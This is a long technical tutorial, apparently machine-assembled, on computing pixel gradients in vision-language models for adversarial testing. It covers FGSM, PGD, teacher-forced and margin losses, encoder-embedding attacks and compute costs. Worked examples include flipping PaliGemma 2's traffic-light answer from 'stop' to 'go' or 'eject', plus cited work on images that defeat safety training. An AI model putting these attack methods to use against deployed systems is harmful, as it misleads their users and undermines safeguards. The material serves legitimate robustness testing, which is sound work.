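# Computing gradients with respect to image inputs in vision-language models for adversarial testing

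## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an image gradient is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. It computes its output scores from the pixels and text using arithmetic that is mostly smooth enough for calculus, so a tiny change in one pixel changes the scores predictably. Anyone who has the model's weights can therefore calculate, for all the pixels at once, whether making each one slightly brighter or darker would push the output towards a mistake. The result is called the input gradient, or image gradient. Since 2013, researchers have used it to find adversarial examples, which are images that look normal to a person but that a neural network gets wrong. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for such images to learn how a model fails.

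### From pixels to next-token scores

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction ...* (2026) describes the usual vision-language model (VLM) as a vision encoder, followed by a projector and then a large language model. PaliGemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google DeepMind, is a convenient example because it has very few extra parts. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes versions for three image sizes, the smallest of which is 224 × 224 pixels.

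Before the photograph reaches the network, ordinary code called the image processor resizes it and rescales its values. The image is now 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. In Transformers, a widely used open-source library of model code, the array that holds these numbers is named pixel_values.

The vision encoder, SigLIP, divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and outputs one feature vector for each of the 256 patches. The projector, a single linear layer in PaliGemma 2, then maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. This produces 256 image tokens, which are vectors of the same width as those for pieces of text. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024), the report on the family's first version, found no clear advantage in more complicated projectors.

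The image tokens go at the front of the sequence, followed by the user's prompt, and the language model, Gemma 2, processes them as one input. It computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

The steps differ somewhat in other VLMs. LLaVA, an early open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), also began with a simple linear projection. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 576 patches per image for LLaVA. Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

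Some recent models use a more complicated path from image to answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. This technique comes from DeepStack, whereas *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the original DeepStack took its extra tokens from higher-resolution crops of the same picture. In either design, one pixel influences the answer along several routes. The gradient is the sum over all of them, so a tester who blocks or forgets one route gets a wrong gradient without any error message.

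### The input gradient

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, the prompt is "What animal is this?" and the right answer is "cat". Let x be the image, y the right answer and θ the model's weights. A loss L(θ, x, y) is a single number that is small when the model gives "cat" a high probability and large when it does not. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-token answer is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability.

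The input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), is the derivative of this number with respect to the image. It has the same shape as the image, with 150,528 entries for the model above. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value of one pixel increases. Backpropagation computes all the entries together by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The prompt stays fixed during this computation, but asking a different question about the same photograph gives a different gradient.

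Training uses the same machinery for the opposite purpose. There the data stay fixed, the derivative is with respect to θ, and an optimiser changes the weights so that the loss falls. For an input gradient the weights stay fixed and the image is the thing that moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one expression:

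min over θ of the average, over the data, of ( max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains a network to withstand such attacks. A tester examining a finished model does only the inner maximisation.

Developers often freeze parts of a VLM, which means that the optimiser does not change those weights. Derivatives can still pass through a frozen encoder to the pixels, provided that the software keeps the necessary records. Which parts they freeze varies. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), only the projector trains, while the encoder and the language model are frozen. The Qwen team trains the projector alone at first and then everything, and Beyer and colleagues froze nothing in their main multimodal training stage.

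### What the tester may change and what the tester knows

A result such as "the model failed" means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack on the cat photograph raises the loss on the right answer, and any wrong animal counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss on an output the tester picked beforehand, such as "teapot", and only that output counts.

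Capability usually comes down to a perturbation budget, ε. The most common form limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, which is simply the largest absolute change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the tester rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, then ε = 8/255 lets all 150,528 values change at once, each by at most 8 of the original brightness levels. Budgets differ widely between VLM tests. *PDA* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses 2/255 by default and goes up to 8/255, while *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 0.002 to 0.005, which on a 0-to-1 scale is roughly half a level to one and a quarter levels. Failure rates at different budgets are therefore not comparable. ε is also only a convenient stand-in for how noticeable a change is to people, and Mądry and colleagues list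 better notions of perceptual similarity as future work.

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Most real attackers of a commercial model have black-box access, which is also the more common assumption in the literature. Of the 65 studies tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access.

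*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard reason for testing under the rarer assumption that the attacker has full knowledge. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. The guide also considers it unreasonable to count on a defence staying secret.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. They used a fairly compute-intensive general-purpose optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS) to search for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make a network assign a label of their choosing. In one well-known example, the classifier AlexNet labels several altered photographs "ostrich", although a person can hardly tell them from the originals.

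A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered both an explanation and a much cheaper method. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The altered image is x′. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient's magnitudes are discarded because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how much another can change. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best attack would therefore move every value as far as the limit allows.

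How much can such small changes achieve? For a straight-line loss, the change is each pixel's movement times its gradient entry, summed over the image. With FGSM all the products are positive, and the sum is

ε × (number of values) × (mean absolute gradient).

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each one changes by ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, in the direction that raises the loss, and the mean absolute gradient is 0.001 (an illustrative figure), each change adds about 0.00003 to the loss on average. Together they add 0.0314 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 4.7. If the loss is cross-entropy, this increase divides the probability of the right token by e^4.7, or roughly 110. For example, if the right token is "cat", its probability would fall from 90% to less than 1%.

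Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a linear model, with the same product of three factors, and concluded that high dimension plus roughly linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. Their results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fit this explanation. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. But 4.7 is a linear estimate, and a VLM is not linear. The gradient changes over a step of 8 brightness levels, so the true rise in the loss may be much smaller or larger.

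### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, did this with the sign method, and Mądry and colleagues identified the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool of constrained optimisation. One update is

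xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, normally well below ε. The symbol Π is the projection: it returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. The budget always refers to the original image x, never to the previous step, so the changes cannot creep outwards. For a targeted attack, y becomes the chosen output and the plus sign before α becomes a minus. (The word "descent" is slightly confusing in the untargeted case, where the loss climbs. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss.)

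For the ℓ∞ budget the projection is only clipping. Kurakin and colleagues combine it with a second requirement, that the result still be a possible image. On the 0-to-255 scale, every value must lie

between max(0, x − ε) and min(255, x + ε).

With ε = 8, a value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. Brightness values must stay between 0 and 255, so a value that began at 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11, and one that began at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, which is one brightness level per step, and their formula for the number of steps gives ten when ε = 8.

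They compared the two approaches on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier Inception v3. FGSM halved the accuracy of the classifier's top prediction even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32. The iterative versions made finer changes and caused more misclassifications at budgets where the picture remained recognisable. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, which matters more for a VLM with billions of weights than it did for Inception. Later work has improved on these update rules, but the loop of gradient, step and projection remains the basis of most white-box tests.

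### Why random noise is a poor substitute

A tester without gradients could add random noise to images and count the failures. That is the right test for some purposes, such as finding out how well a model performs on images from a cheap camera. The arithmetic above shows why it is a very bad way to find the worst case.

If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, about half the movements raise the loss and half lower it, so the expected change under the linear estimate is zero. If every gradient entry has magnitude 0.001, the typical size of the change is 0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. Moving each value according to its gradient's sign gave an estimated change of 4.7 with the same step size, which is nearly 400 times as large and more than any realistic number of random draws would produce.

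Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the effect on MNIST. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference when they trained networks to resist attack. A network trained on randomly perturbed digits still had an error rate of at least 86% on FGSM images, while training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

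A gradient search can prove a failure by finding a harmful image, but it cannot rule out failure, because a better search might succeed where it found none. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness measured with white-box attacks as an upper bound on robustness in the true worst case.

### From classifiers to VLMs

FGSM and PGD need only a differentiable path from pixels to a loss, which a VLM has, so the output doesn't have to be a class label. The image is easier to attack this way than the text, because pixel values are nearly continuous and can be shifted by as little as 1/255, while text is made of discrete tokens. Ye and colleagues describe the continuous, high-dimensional image input as a weak link for this reason.

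Attacks on VLMs began to appear in large numbers in 2023. The survey by Jain and colleagues cites work from that year in which Zhao and colleagues manipulated the responses of several open models, Dong and colleagues used images computed on other networks to make Google's Bard describe images wrongly, and Qi and colleagues found that adversarial images could defeat a model's safety training. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes its gradients through the vision encoder alone and concludes that current VLMs are still vulnerable.

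NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows that the method used against older image classifiers carries over directly. The test gives PaliGemma 2 a picture of a red traffic light and asks whether to stop or go. At step 4 of a 20-step PGD run, the logit for "stop" was still ahead, 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8 "go" led 13.3 to 9.1, and at the end it led 13.7 to 5.6. The demonstration uses one image and one prompt, so it gives no failure rate. Older classifiers could only be wrong within a fixed list of labels, but NVIDIA used the same procedure to make the model answer "eject", which the designer of a traffic system would probably never have planned for.

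## Losses on the model's text output

In the cat photograph example, the correct answer was a single token, so the loss was a single logarithm. Most VLM answers contain many tokens, and the model selects each one before computing the next. This selection is discrete, so a tiny change to a pixel either leaves the selected token unchanged or replaces it with another. The derivative of the selected token with respect to the pixel is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a tester cannot get a useful gradient by differentiating the generated text.

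### Scoring a fixed answer in one pass

The usual way round this is teacher forcing, a technique from the training of language models. The tester writes an answer Y = (y₁, …, y_N) in advance, appends it to the image and the question, and runs the model once over the whole sequence. Each answer position has access only to what comes before it, so this single pass yields the probability of every answer token given the image x, the question q and the earlier tokens of Y. The loss is the sum

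L(x, q, Y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every term in the loss is a smooth function of the pixels. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that this loss is more practical than one on the model's own output, because a gradient through decoding would have to follow a long chain of steps that a GPU cannot run in parallel.

Suppose Y is "A teapot." and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11, or about 3.1. The product of the probabilities is 0.045, so a model that samples from its unmodified probabilities would write exactly this answer 4.5% of the time.

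Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. It is certain to reproduce Y if the summed loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, because every token of Y then has a probability above one half. But many programs report the mean loss over tokens, which can be low even when the model fails to reproduce Y. For example, if the first token of a 20-token target has a probability of 5% and the other 19 each have 99%, the mean loss is only 0.16. The model will almost certainly start with a different token, and the other 19 probabilities will no longer apply because they assume the first token was correct.

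*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers altered 200 photographs to obtain the caption "A coconut." and describe cases in which the teacher-forced loss fell to near zero while the model still described the photograph correctly. They also cite an earlier observation by Bailey and colleagues that the gap widens as the target gets longer. The general phenomenon is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Only 9 of the 200 images fell into the gap group, and the threshold for membership used a loss on the vision encoder alone. The token for "coconut" also ranked exactly 3,488th in the vocabulary for every image, altered or not. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, which puts its loss above 8.1 and the mean over three tokens above 2.7, far from the near-zero loss reported. An identical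 rank across 200 different photographs looks more like a measurement error than a property of the model.

The safe practice is to let the model generate freely from the finished image and to count only what it writes.

### Cross-entropy, targeted and untargeted

The same sum serves both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack looks for

max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, q, Y_right)

and a targeted attack looks for

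min over allowed δ of L(x + δ, q, Y_target).

A weakness of untargeted cross-entropy is that its gradient becomes very small when the model assigns the correct token a probability near 1. The derivative of −log p with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p), so at p = 99.99% the whole gradient shrinks by a factor of 10,000. PGD's sign step discards magnitudes, but in low-precision arithmetic some of these values round to zero and lose their signs.

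A larger problem is that a question about a photograph has many right answers. An attack can lower the probability of "cat" and leave the model saying "kitten", or lower the probability of the first word of "The animal is a cat" and get the same statement reworded. In both cases the loss rises but the answer is still correct. How the tester counts successes therefore matters as much as the loss. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, count an untargeted attack as successful if the text differs from the model's answer to the clean image, which is a generous standard. Scoring the new answer against human reference answers is stricter.

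An untargeted attack can also work without a reference answer. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) raises the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. With no effective limit on pixel changes (ε = 1.0), its best setting multiplied entropy by 5.08 on average. At ε = 0.01, entropy still rose reliably, but by less. Higher entropy makes output less stable, but entropy alone does not measure errors, because a model can still answer correctly when its entropy is high.

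A targeted attack avoids the problem of synonyms because success depends only on whether the output contains the target, but this criterion is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues used five harmless or evasive replies as targets, such as "Hello, Good morning.", with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and required an exact match. Plain PGD on the teacher-forced loss succeeded in 92.8% of cases on InternVL-2.5, 69.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 26.8% on Qwen2.5-VL.

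A targeted attack's failure may reflect the choice of target text or optimiser more than the model's robustness. PGD's result does not show that Qwen2.5-VL is robust, because an attack that replaces PGD's update rule with the Adam optimiser reached 85.6% on the same images. Neither rule is always better, since PGD reached 38% on a second set of images and the Adam version 31%. The target text matters too. Luo and colleagues found "not sure" much harder to obtain than "metaphor", although "not sure" is a far more natural reply to a question about a picture.

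### The logit margin

Greedy decoding depends only on which logit is largest, and a loss can address that directly. Write ℓ(v) for the logit of token v at step t. The logit margin, as Wang and colleagues define it, is

Δₜ = ℓ(yₜ) − max over v ≠ yₜ of ℓ(v)

If the margin Δₜ is positive, greedy decoding picks yₜ. A targeted attack raises the margin of each target token until all are positive, and an untargeted attack lowers the margin of the correct token until it is negative. The margin's derivative is always +1 with respect to the logit of yₜ and −1 with respect to the logit of the highest-scoring other token, so it does not shrink as the model becomes more confident, unlike the gradient of cross-entropy. The tester can also use max(0, κ − Δₜ) as the loss for each target token, so that only tokens with margins below a chosen value κ contribute to the gradient.

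The margin depends on only two tokens at a time, and the strongest rival can change from one step to the next, so the search may lower one competitor's score only for another to take its place. The strongest rival to "cat" may also be "Cat" or "kitten", in which case a negative margin does not indicate a mistake. A positive margin does not guarantee that the deployed system will produce the favored token if it samples its output, since a margin of 0.1 gives odds of only 1.1 to 1 over the nearest rival.

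### The traffic-light test in numbers

NVIDIA's test on PaliGemma 2 uses the simplest form of this idea, a difference between two named logits. The unaltered picture produces the one-word answer "stop". The loss, which PGD lowers, is

loss = −(ℓ(go) − ℓ(stop)) = ℓ(stop) − ℓ(go)

At step 4 of 20, the logit for "stop" is 13.125 and the logit for "go" is 11.812, so the loss is 1.313. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by another. The odds between two tokens are therefore e raised to the difference of their logits. Here e^1.313 is about 3.7, so "stop" is about 3.7 times as probable as "go".

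At step 20 the logits are 5.562 and 13.688, so the loss is −8.126. The odds are now about 3,400 to 1 (e^8.126) in favour of "go", a change by a factor of roughly 12,500 over sixteen steps.

Most of the change in the gap between the two logits came from suppressing the right answer, "stop". Its logit fell by 7.6, while the logit for "go" rose by 1.9. "Go" led from step 8 onwards, so the later steps widened the lead more than greedy decoding required.

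These odds compare only two tokens. A loss that compares "go" with "stop" can keep falling while some other word becomes more likely than both. This risk is greater with a less natural target such as "eject", since "go" itself might become the most likely answer. The full margin guards against this because it takes the maximum over every token other than the target. In NVIDIA's case, the model did generate "go" when given the altered image.

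NVIDIA's write-up states no pixel budget or step size, so the result shows that the gradient reaches the pixels and can reverse the answer, but not how small a change is enough. A smaller problem is that the code uses only the first token of each word. This is harmless for a short word that is a single token, but if the tokenizer splits the word, the loss covers only a fragment of it. Many tokenizers also assign different tokens to a word depending on whether a space precedes it.

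### When the answer is long or reasoning comes first

A first-token loss suits PaliGemma because its answer here is one word. A model that answers in full sentences might reply "Based on the image, you should stop." Its first token is then "Based", so PGD could reverse the order of the "stop" and "go" logits at that position without changing the advice.

One remedy is to teacher-force the opening, "Based on the image, you should", and compare the two logits at the next position. This works as long as the model still opens that way on the altered image. If the perturbation changes the opening, the loss is computed at a position that no longer occurs. Teacher-forcing a complete target sentence covers this case, but the attack then has to control more tokens. When Wang and colleagues used random strings of unrelated words as targets, their attack on InternVL-2.5 reproduced strings of up to 60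 words more than 90% of the time on the question used to compute the image. Success declined gradually as the length approached 100 words.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer make the difficulty worse. Suppose the tester records the reasoning for the clean picture, which includes "the light is red", and then computes the loss on the final word. The fixed text now argues for "stop" in plain language, and the pixels have to overcome it. In actual use the altered picture might have led the model to write "the light is green" several hundred tokens earlier, with "go" following naturally. The opposite error is possible as well: a loss on the first few words may be very low, and the model then reasons its way back to the right answer. (A few models reason in hidden vectors instead of text, which leaves no written reasoning to hold fixed.)

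A tester can reduce the mismatch by periodically having the model generate new text from the current image and computing the next gradients on that text. This requires extra generation, and the loss jumps whenever the text changes. Gradients computed on fixed text that the model never wrote can still change what it does write, at least when the aim is as loose as prolonging the output. To make a model generate without stopping, Wang and colleagues computed their loss over a repeated filler sentence, which they removed before testing. InternVL-2.5 then wrote more than 6,000 tokens on average at a budget of 8/255, on questions that the optimisation had not used.

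### Dependence on the question

Because the gradient changes with the question, a perturbation computed for one question may have little effect with another. In Wang and colleagues' tests on InternVL-2.5, PGD images produced the target reply in 92.8% of cases with the original question, 34.1% with a rephrased question and 3.5% with an unrelated one. The traffic-light prompt never changes, so it is the only prompt that test needs. For an assistant that takes any question, testing with a single prompt would badly understate the effort an attacker needs.

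The obvious remedy is to sum the loss over several questions q₁, …, q_K and find one δ that lowers the total. Luo and colleagues did this in 2024 with the target word "unknown" on three models. Images optimized with a single prompt transferred poorly to other prompts. Using five prompts helped a good deal, but going beyond about ten added little. Transfer improved further when they also adjusted the prompts' embeddings during the search to counteract the image, so that the perturbation had to work on harder prompts than the written ones.

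The order of operations matters when PGD handles several prompts. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NullEdit*, average the raw gradients and take the sign only afterwards:

ḡ = (1/K) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(x, qⱼ), then a step along sign(ḡ)

Averaging the gradients over the prompts gives the gradient of the average loss. Taking the sign of each prompt's gradient first and then using the majority sign can give a different result. If one pixel value has gradient entries of +0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 for three prompts, the average is positive, and a small increase in the value raises the total loss. The majority sign is negative, which is the wrong direction.

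NullEdit protects photographs from AI image editors that use a VLM to interpret the instruction. It perturbs a picture so that these editors leave it unchanged. Its loss acts on the VLM's hidden states because the text output plays no part in the edit, but the averaging step is the same for any loss. Huang and colleagues optimised over eight editing instructions and tested on four others. When they increased the number of instructions from one to eight, an automatic score for how well the editor followed the held-out instructions fell from −0.758 to −1.350. Across two editors, the protection kept 91% and 95% of its strength on held-out instructions. However, the held-out instructions resembled those used in the optimisation, which already included "glasses" and "beard" when "hat" was tested as a new instruction.

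Rephrasings of a single question help much less. When Wang and colleagues added rephrased questions to plain PGD, success on unrelated questions rose from 1.2% to 12.2%. It exceeded 95% only when they also added a loss term that makes the model attend more to the image than to the question. With that term, success peaked at three questions and fell at four or more, since one image had to work for all of them.

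### Optimising on unrelated questions

In *QAVA* (query-agnostic visual attack), Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked whether the questions need to relate to the image. QAVA draws questions at random from VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, so a picture of a beach may come with a question about the colour of a bus. The model's answer on the clean image serves as the label for an untargeted attack.

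The main tests use InstructBLIP, a VLM whose projector, the Q-Former, takes in the question as well as the image and passes 32 vectors to the language model. Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss on the text output with the squared distance between the Q-Former's output for the clean image and for the altered one. They ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on 32 images, then put 50 real questions to the model about each. The clean images scored 78.0 on the collection's standard accuracy measure. The altered images scored as follows, where lower means a stronger attack:

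| Questions used in the search | Loss on text output | Loss on Q-Former output |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 test questions themselves | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 10 random questions | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |

With the loss on text, an attacker using random questions does substantial damage but falls 12 points short of one who knows the test questions. With the loss on the Q-Former's output, that gap almost disappears, and one irrelevant question works nearly as well as 25. Probably the text loss disrupts what the model needs to answer the chosen questions, while the Q-Former loss damages the image representation for any question. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why irrelevant questions work.

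Across eight models, ten random questions with the Q-Former loss beat 25 with the text loss on six, but the text loss was stronger on two versions of the older BLIP-2. The sample of 32 images is also small, and the overall score doesn't show how much the damage varies by question type. Under the ten-question Q-Former attack, the score on yes-or-no questions was still 73.8, where guessing would get about half right, while the score on open-ended questions fell from 67.0 to 22.1.

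QAVA is useful for testing whether a model can still use an image at all. It cannot replace a targeted loss, because it doesn't let the tester choose which wrong answer the model gives.

### What a gradient step costs

A forward pass through a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. In training, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it computes derivatives with respect to each layer's inputs and also with respect to its weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and needs only the derivatives with respect to the inputs, so its backward pass costs roughly as much as one more forward pass. For 7 billion parameters and 600 tokens, which is enough for LLaVA's 576 image tokens and a short exchange, one step takes about

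4 × 7×10⁹ × 600 ≈ 1.7×10¹³ operations.

This estimate leaves out the vision encoder and the part of attention that grows with the square of the sequence length, both of which are small at this size. On a GPU that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, a step takes about 0.04 seconds and a 300-step run about 13 seconds. With ten prompts and 1,000 images, the same test takes about 35 hours. Runtime grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that their method took 3.53 times as long as plain PGD with three questions and 1.12 times as long with one.

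Memory is often the tighter limit. The weights take 14 GB at two bytes each, both in ordinary generation and in an attack. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients or optimiser state that training requires, and the image gradient takes only about a megabyte. The rest of the memory holds activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs many of them because the derivative of a softmax or an activation function depends on its input or output. A gradient computation must therefore keep these values for every layer at once, while ordinary generation can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them.

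A typical model of this size has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. One such array for 600 tokens takes 4.9 MB, and with roughly 14 arrays per layer the total is about 2.2 GB. This total grows with the number of tokens, so high-resolution images and long reasoning take a lot of memory. A tester who runs out of memory can store only the input to each layer, about 157 MB in total, and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing adds roughly one forward pass and brings the step to 2.5×10¹³ operations. With several prompts, the tester can process them one at a time and add up the gradients, so peak memory stays close to that of a single prompt.

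A loss computed before the language model avoids most of this memory use and computation. Zhang and colleagues report 32.6 GB of GPU memory for the text loss on InstructBLIP and 6.3 GB for the Q-Former loss, although the difference probably includes the language model's weights as well as its activations. Their ten-question attack took 387 seconds, compared with 7,788 seconds for the text loss on all 50 test questions. The vision encoder alone is smaller still, with 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs tested in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*.

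## Losses on image embeddings and internal activations

A tester can avoid most of the computation a text loss requires by basing the loss on the vision encoder's output instead. Backpropagation then runs only through the encoder, the search needs no question or reference answer, and the tester can try the same altered image with any prompt. The tester runs the language model only at the end, to check what it writes about the finished image.

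### Pushing an embedding away, or pulling it towards another

Write f(x) for the encoder's output, the set of feature vectors also known as the image embedding. An untargeted attack moves the embedding as far as it can from where it started:

max over allowed δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

A targeted attack needs a second image and moves the embedding towards that image's:

min over allowed δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖²

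The tester computes f(x) and f(x_target) once, since both are constants, and PGD works as before. In the traffic-light test, x_target could be a photograph of a green light, which the tester hopes will make the model answer "go". The tester has less choice of target than with a text loss, because it is hard to think of a photograph that stands for "eject" or "not sure".

Many attacks replace the squared distance with cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which depends only on the directions of the two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, compared the two on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. They used CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Captions for the clean images scored 115.5. A Euclidean-distance loss lowered the score to 39.6, and cosine similarity lowered it to 7.1. They argue that Euclidean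 distance was less effective because it can grow through large changes in a few dimensions that barely affect the rest of the model.

### Why the untargeted search starts from noise

Before the first step of its untargeted attack, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to the image. The reason lies in the loss. By the chain rule,

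∇_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = 2 Jᵀ ( f(x + δ) − f(x) )

where J is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero too. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD never leaves the original image. With a little noise η, the bracket becomes roughly Jη and the gradient roughly 2JᵀJη, which is enough to start the search.

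Cosine similarity has the same flat point, because an embedding's similarity with itself is already at its maximum. The targeted loss doesn't have this flat point unless the two images have the same embedding.

Noise of 10⁻⁶ on a 0-to-1 scale is about one four-thousandth of a brightness level. It works in 32-bit arithmetic, but VLMs usually run in 16-bit formats, where neighbouring values around 0.5 are at least 0.0002 apart. Rounding then removes the noise, and the gradient is zero again. A random starting point anywhere within the full budget is safer.

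### Pooled embeddings, patch features and CLIP's text score

LLaVA and many other VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP's image encoder outputs a vector for each patch and one more, the class token, which pools information from the whole picture. CLIP also has a text encoder. If g(x) is the pooled image embedding and h(t) the embedding of a text t, the image-text score is

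s(x, t) = cos( g(x), h(t) )

When CLIP is used as a classifier, it picks the label with the highest score. To make it label an image of a cat as a teapot, a tester raises s(x + δ, "a photo of a teapot") − s(x + δ, "a photo of a cat"). CLIP multiplies these scores by about 100 before the softmax, so an increase of 0.05 in the difference multiplies the odds of "teapot" over "cat" by e⁵, or about 150.

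This is the right loss for a CLIP classifier or an image search engine, but LLaVA passes the patch features to its language model and doesn't use the text encoder or the class token. A loss on the pooled embedding therefore affects LLaVA's answers only to the extent that the same pixel changes also alter the patch features. Mei and colleagues compared these targets on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, using cosine similarity to the clean features as the loss. Attacking the class token alone lowered the caption score to 25.5, attacking the class token and patches together lowered it to 10.5, and attacking the patches alone lowered it to 7.1.

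They also prove that a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the patch features at no more than about 3/√n of its size, where n is the number of patches (0.19 for 256 patches). The proof covers a single attention layer in which every patch receives nearly equal attention, so the measured scores are better evidence than this bound.

The tester should put the loss on the exact features the language model receives. LLaVA takes them from CLIP's second-to-last layer, and Qwen3-VL takes them from several depths of its encoder. A loss on the last layer alone would target slightly different features from the ones LLaVA uses, and would miss those Qwen3-VL takes from earlier layers.

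Placing the loss after the projector can also help. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks robot-control models through the VLMs they were built from, does this for a model with two vision encoders. Optimizing a loss on the encoders' separate outputs can produce changes that the projector then removes or weakens.

For a linear projector with weight matrix W, Mei and colleagues show that a change Δz in the features changes the image tokens by at least σ_min(W)·‖Δz‖, where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W. They measured a σ_min of 0.597 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which would mean that at least about 60% of any change gets through. However, LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so the bound doesn't strictly cover it. The bound also doesn't help with a projector that compresses. Qwen2.5-VL turns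 four vectors of 1,280 numbers each (5,120 in total) into one image token of 3,584 numbers, so changes in some directions must be lost.

### What encoder-only attacks achieve

Mei and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, running 100 PGD steps through a CLIP encoder and evaluating on 500 images. The averages over the three models were:

| Task | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
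| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
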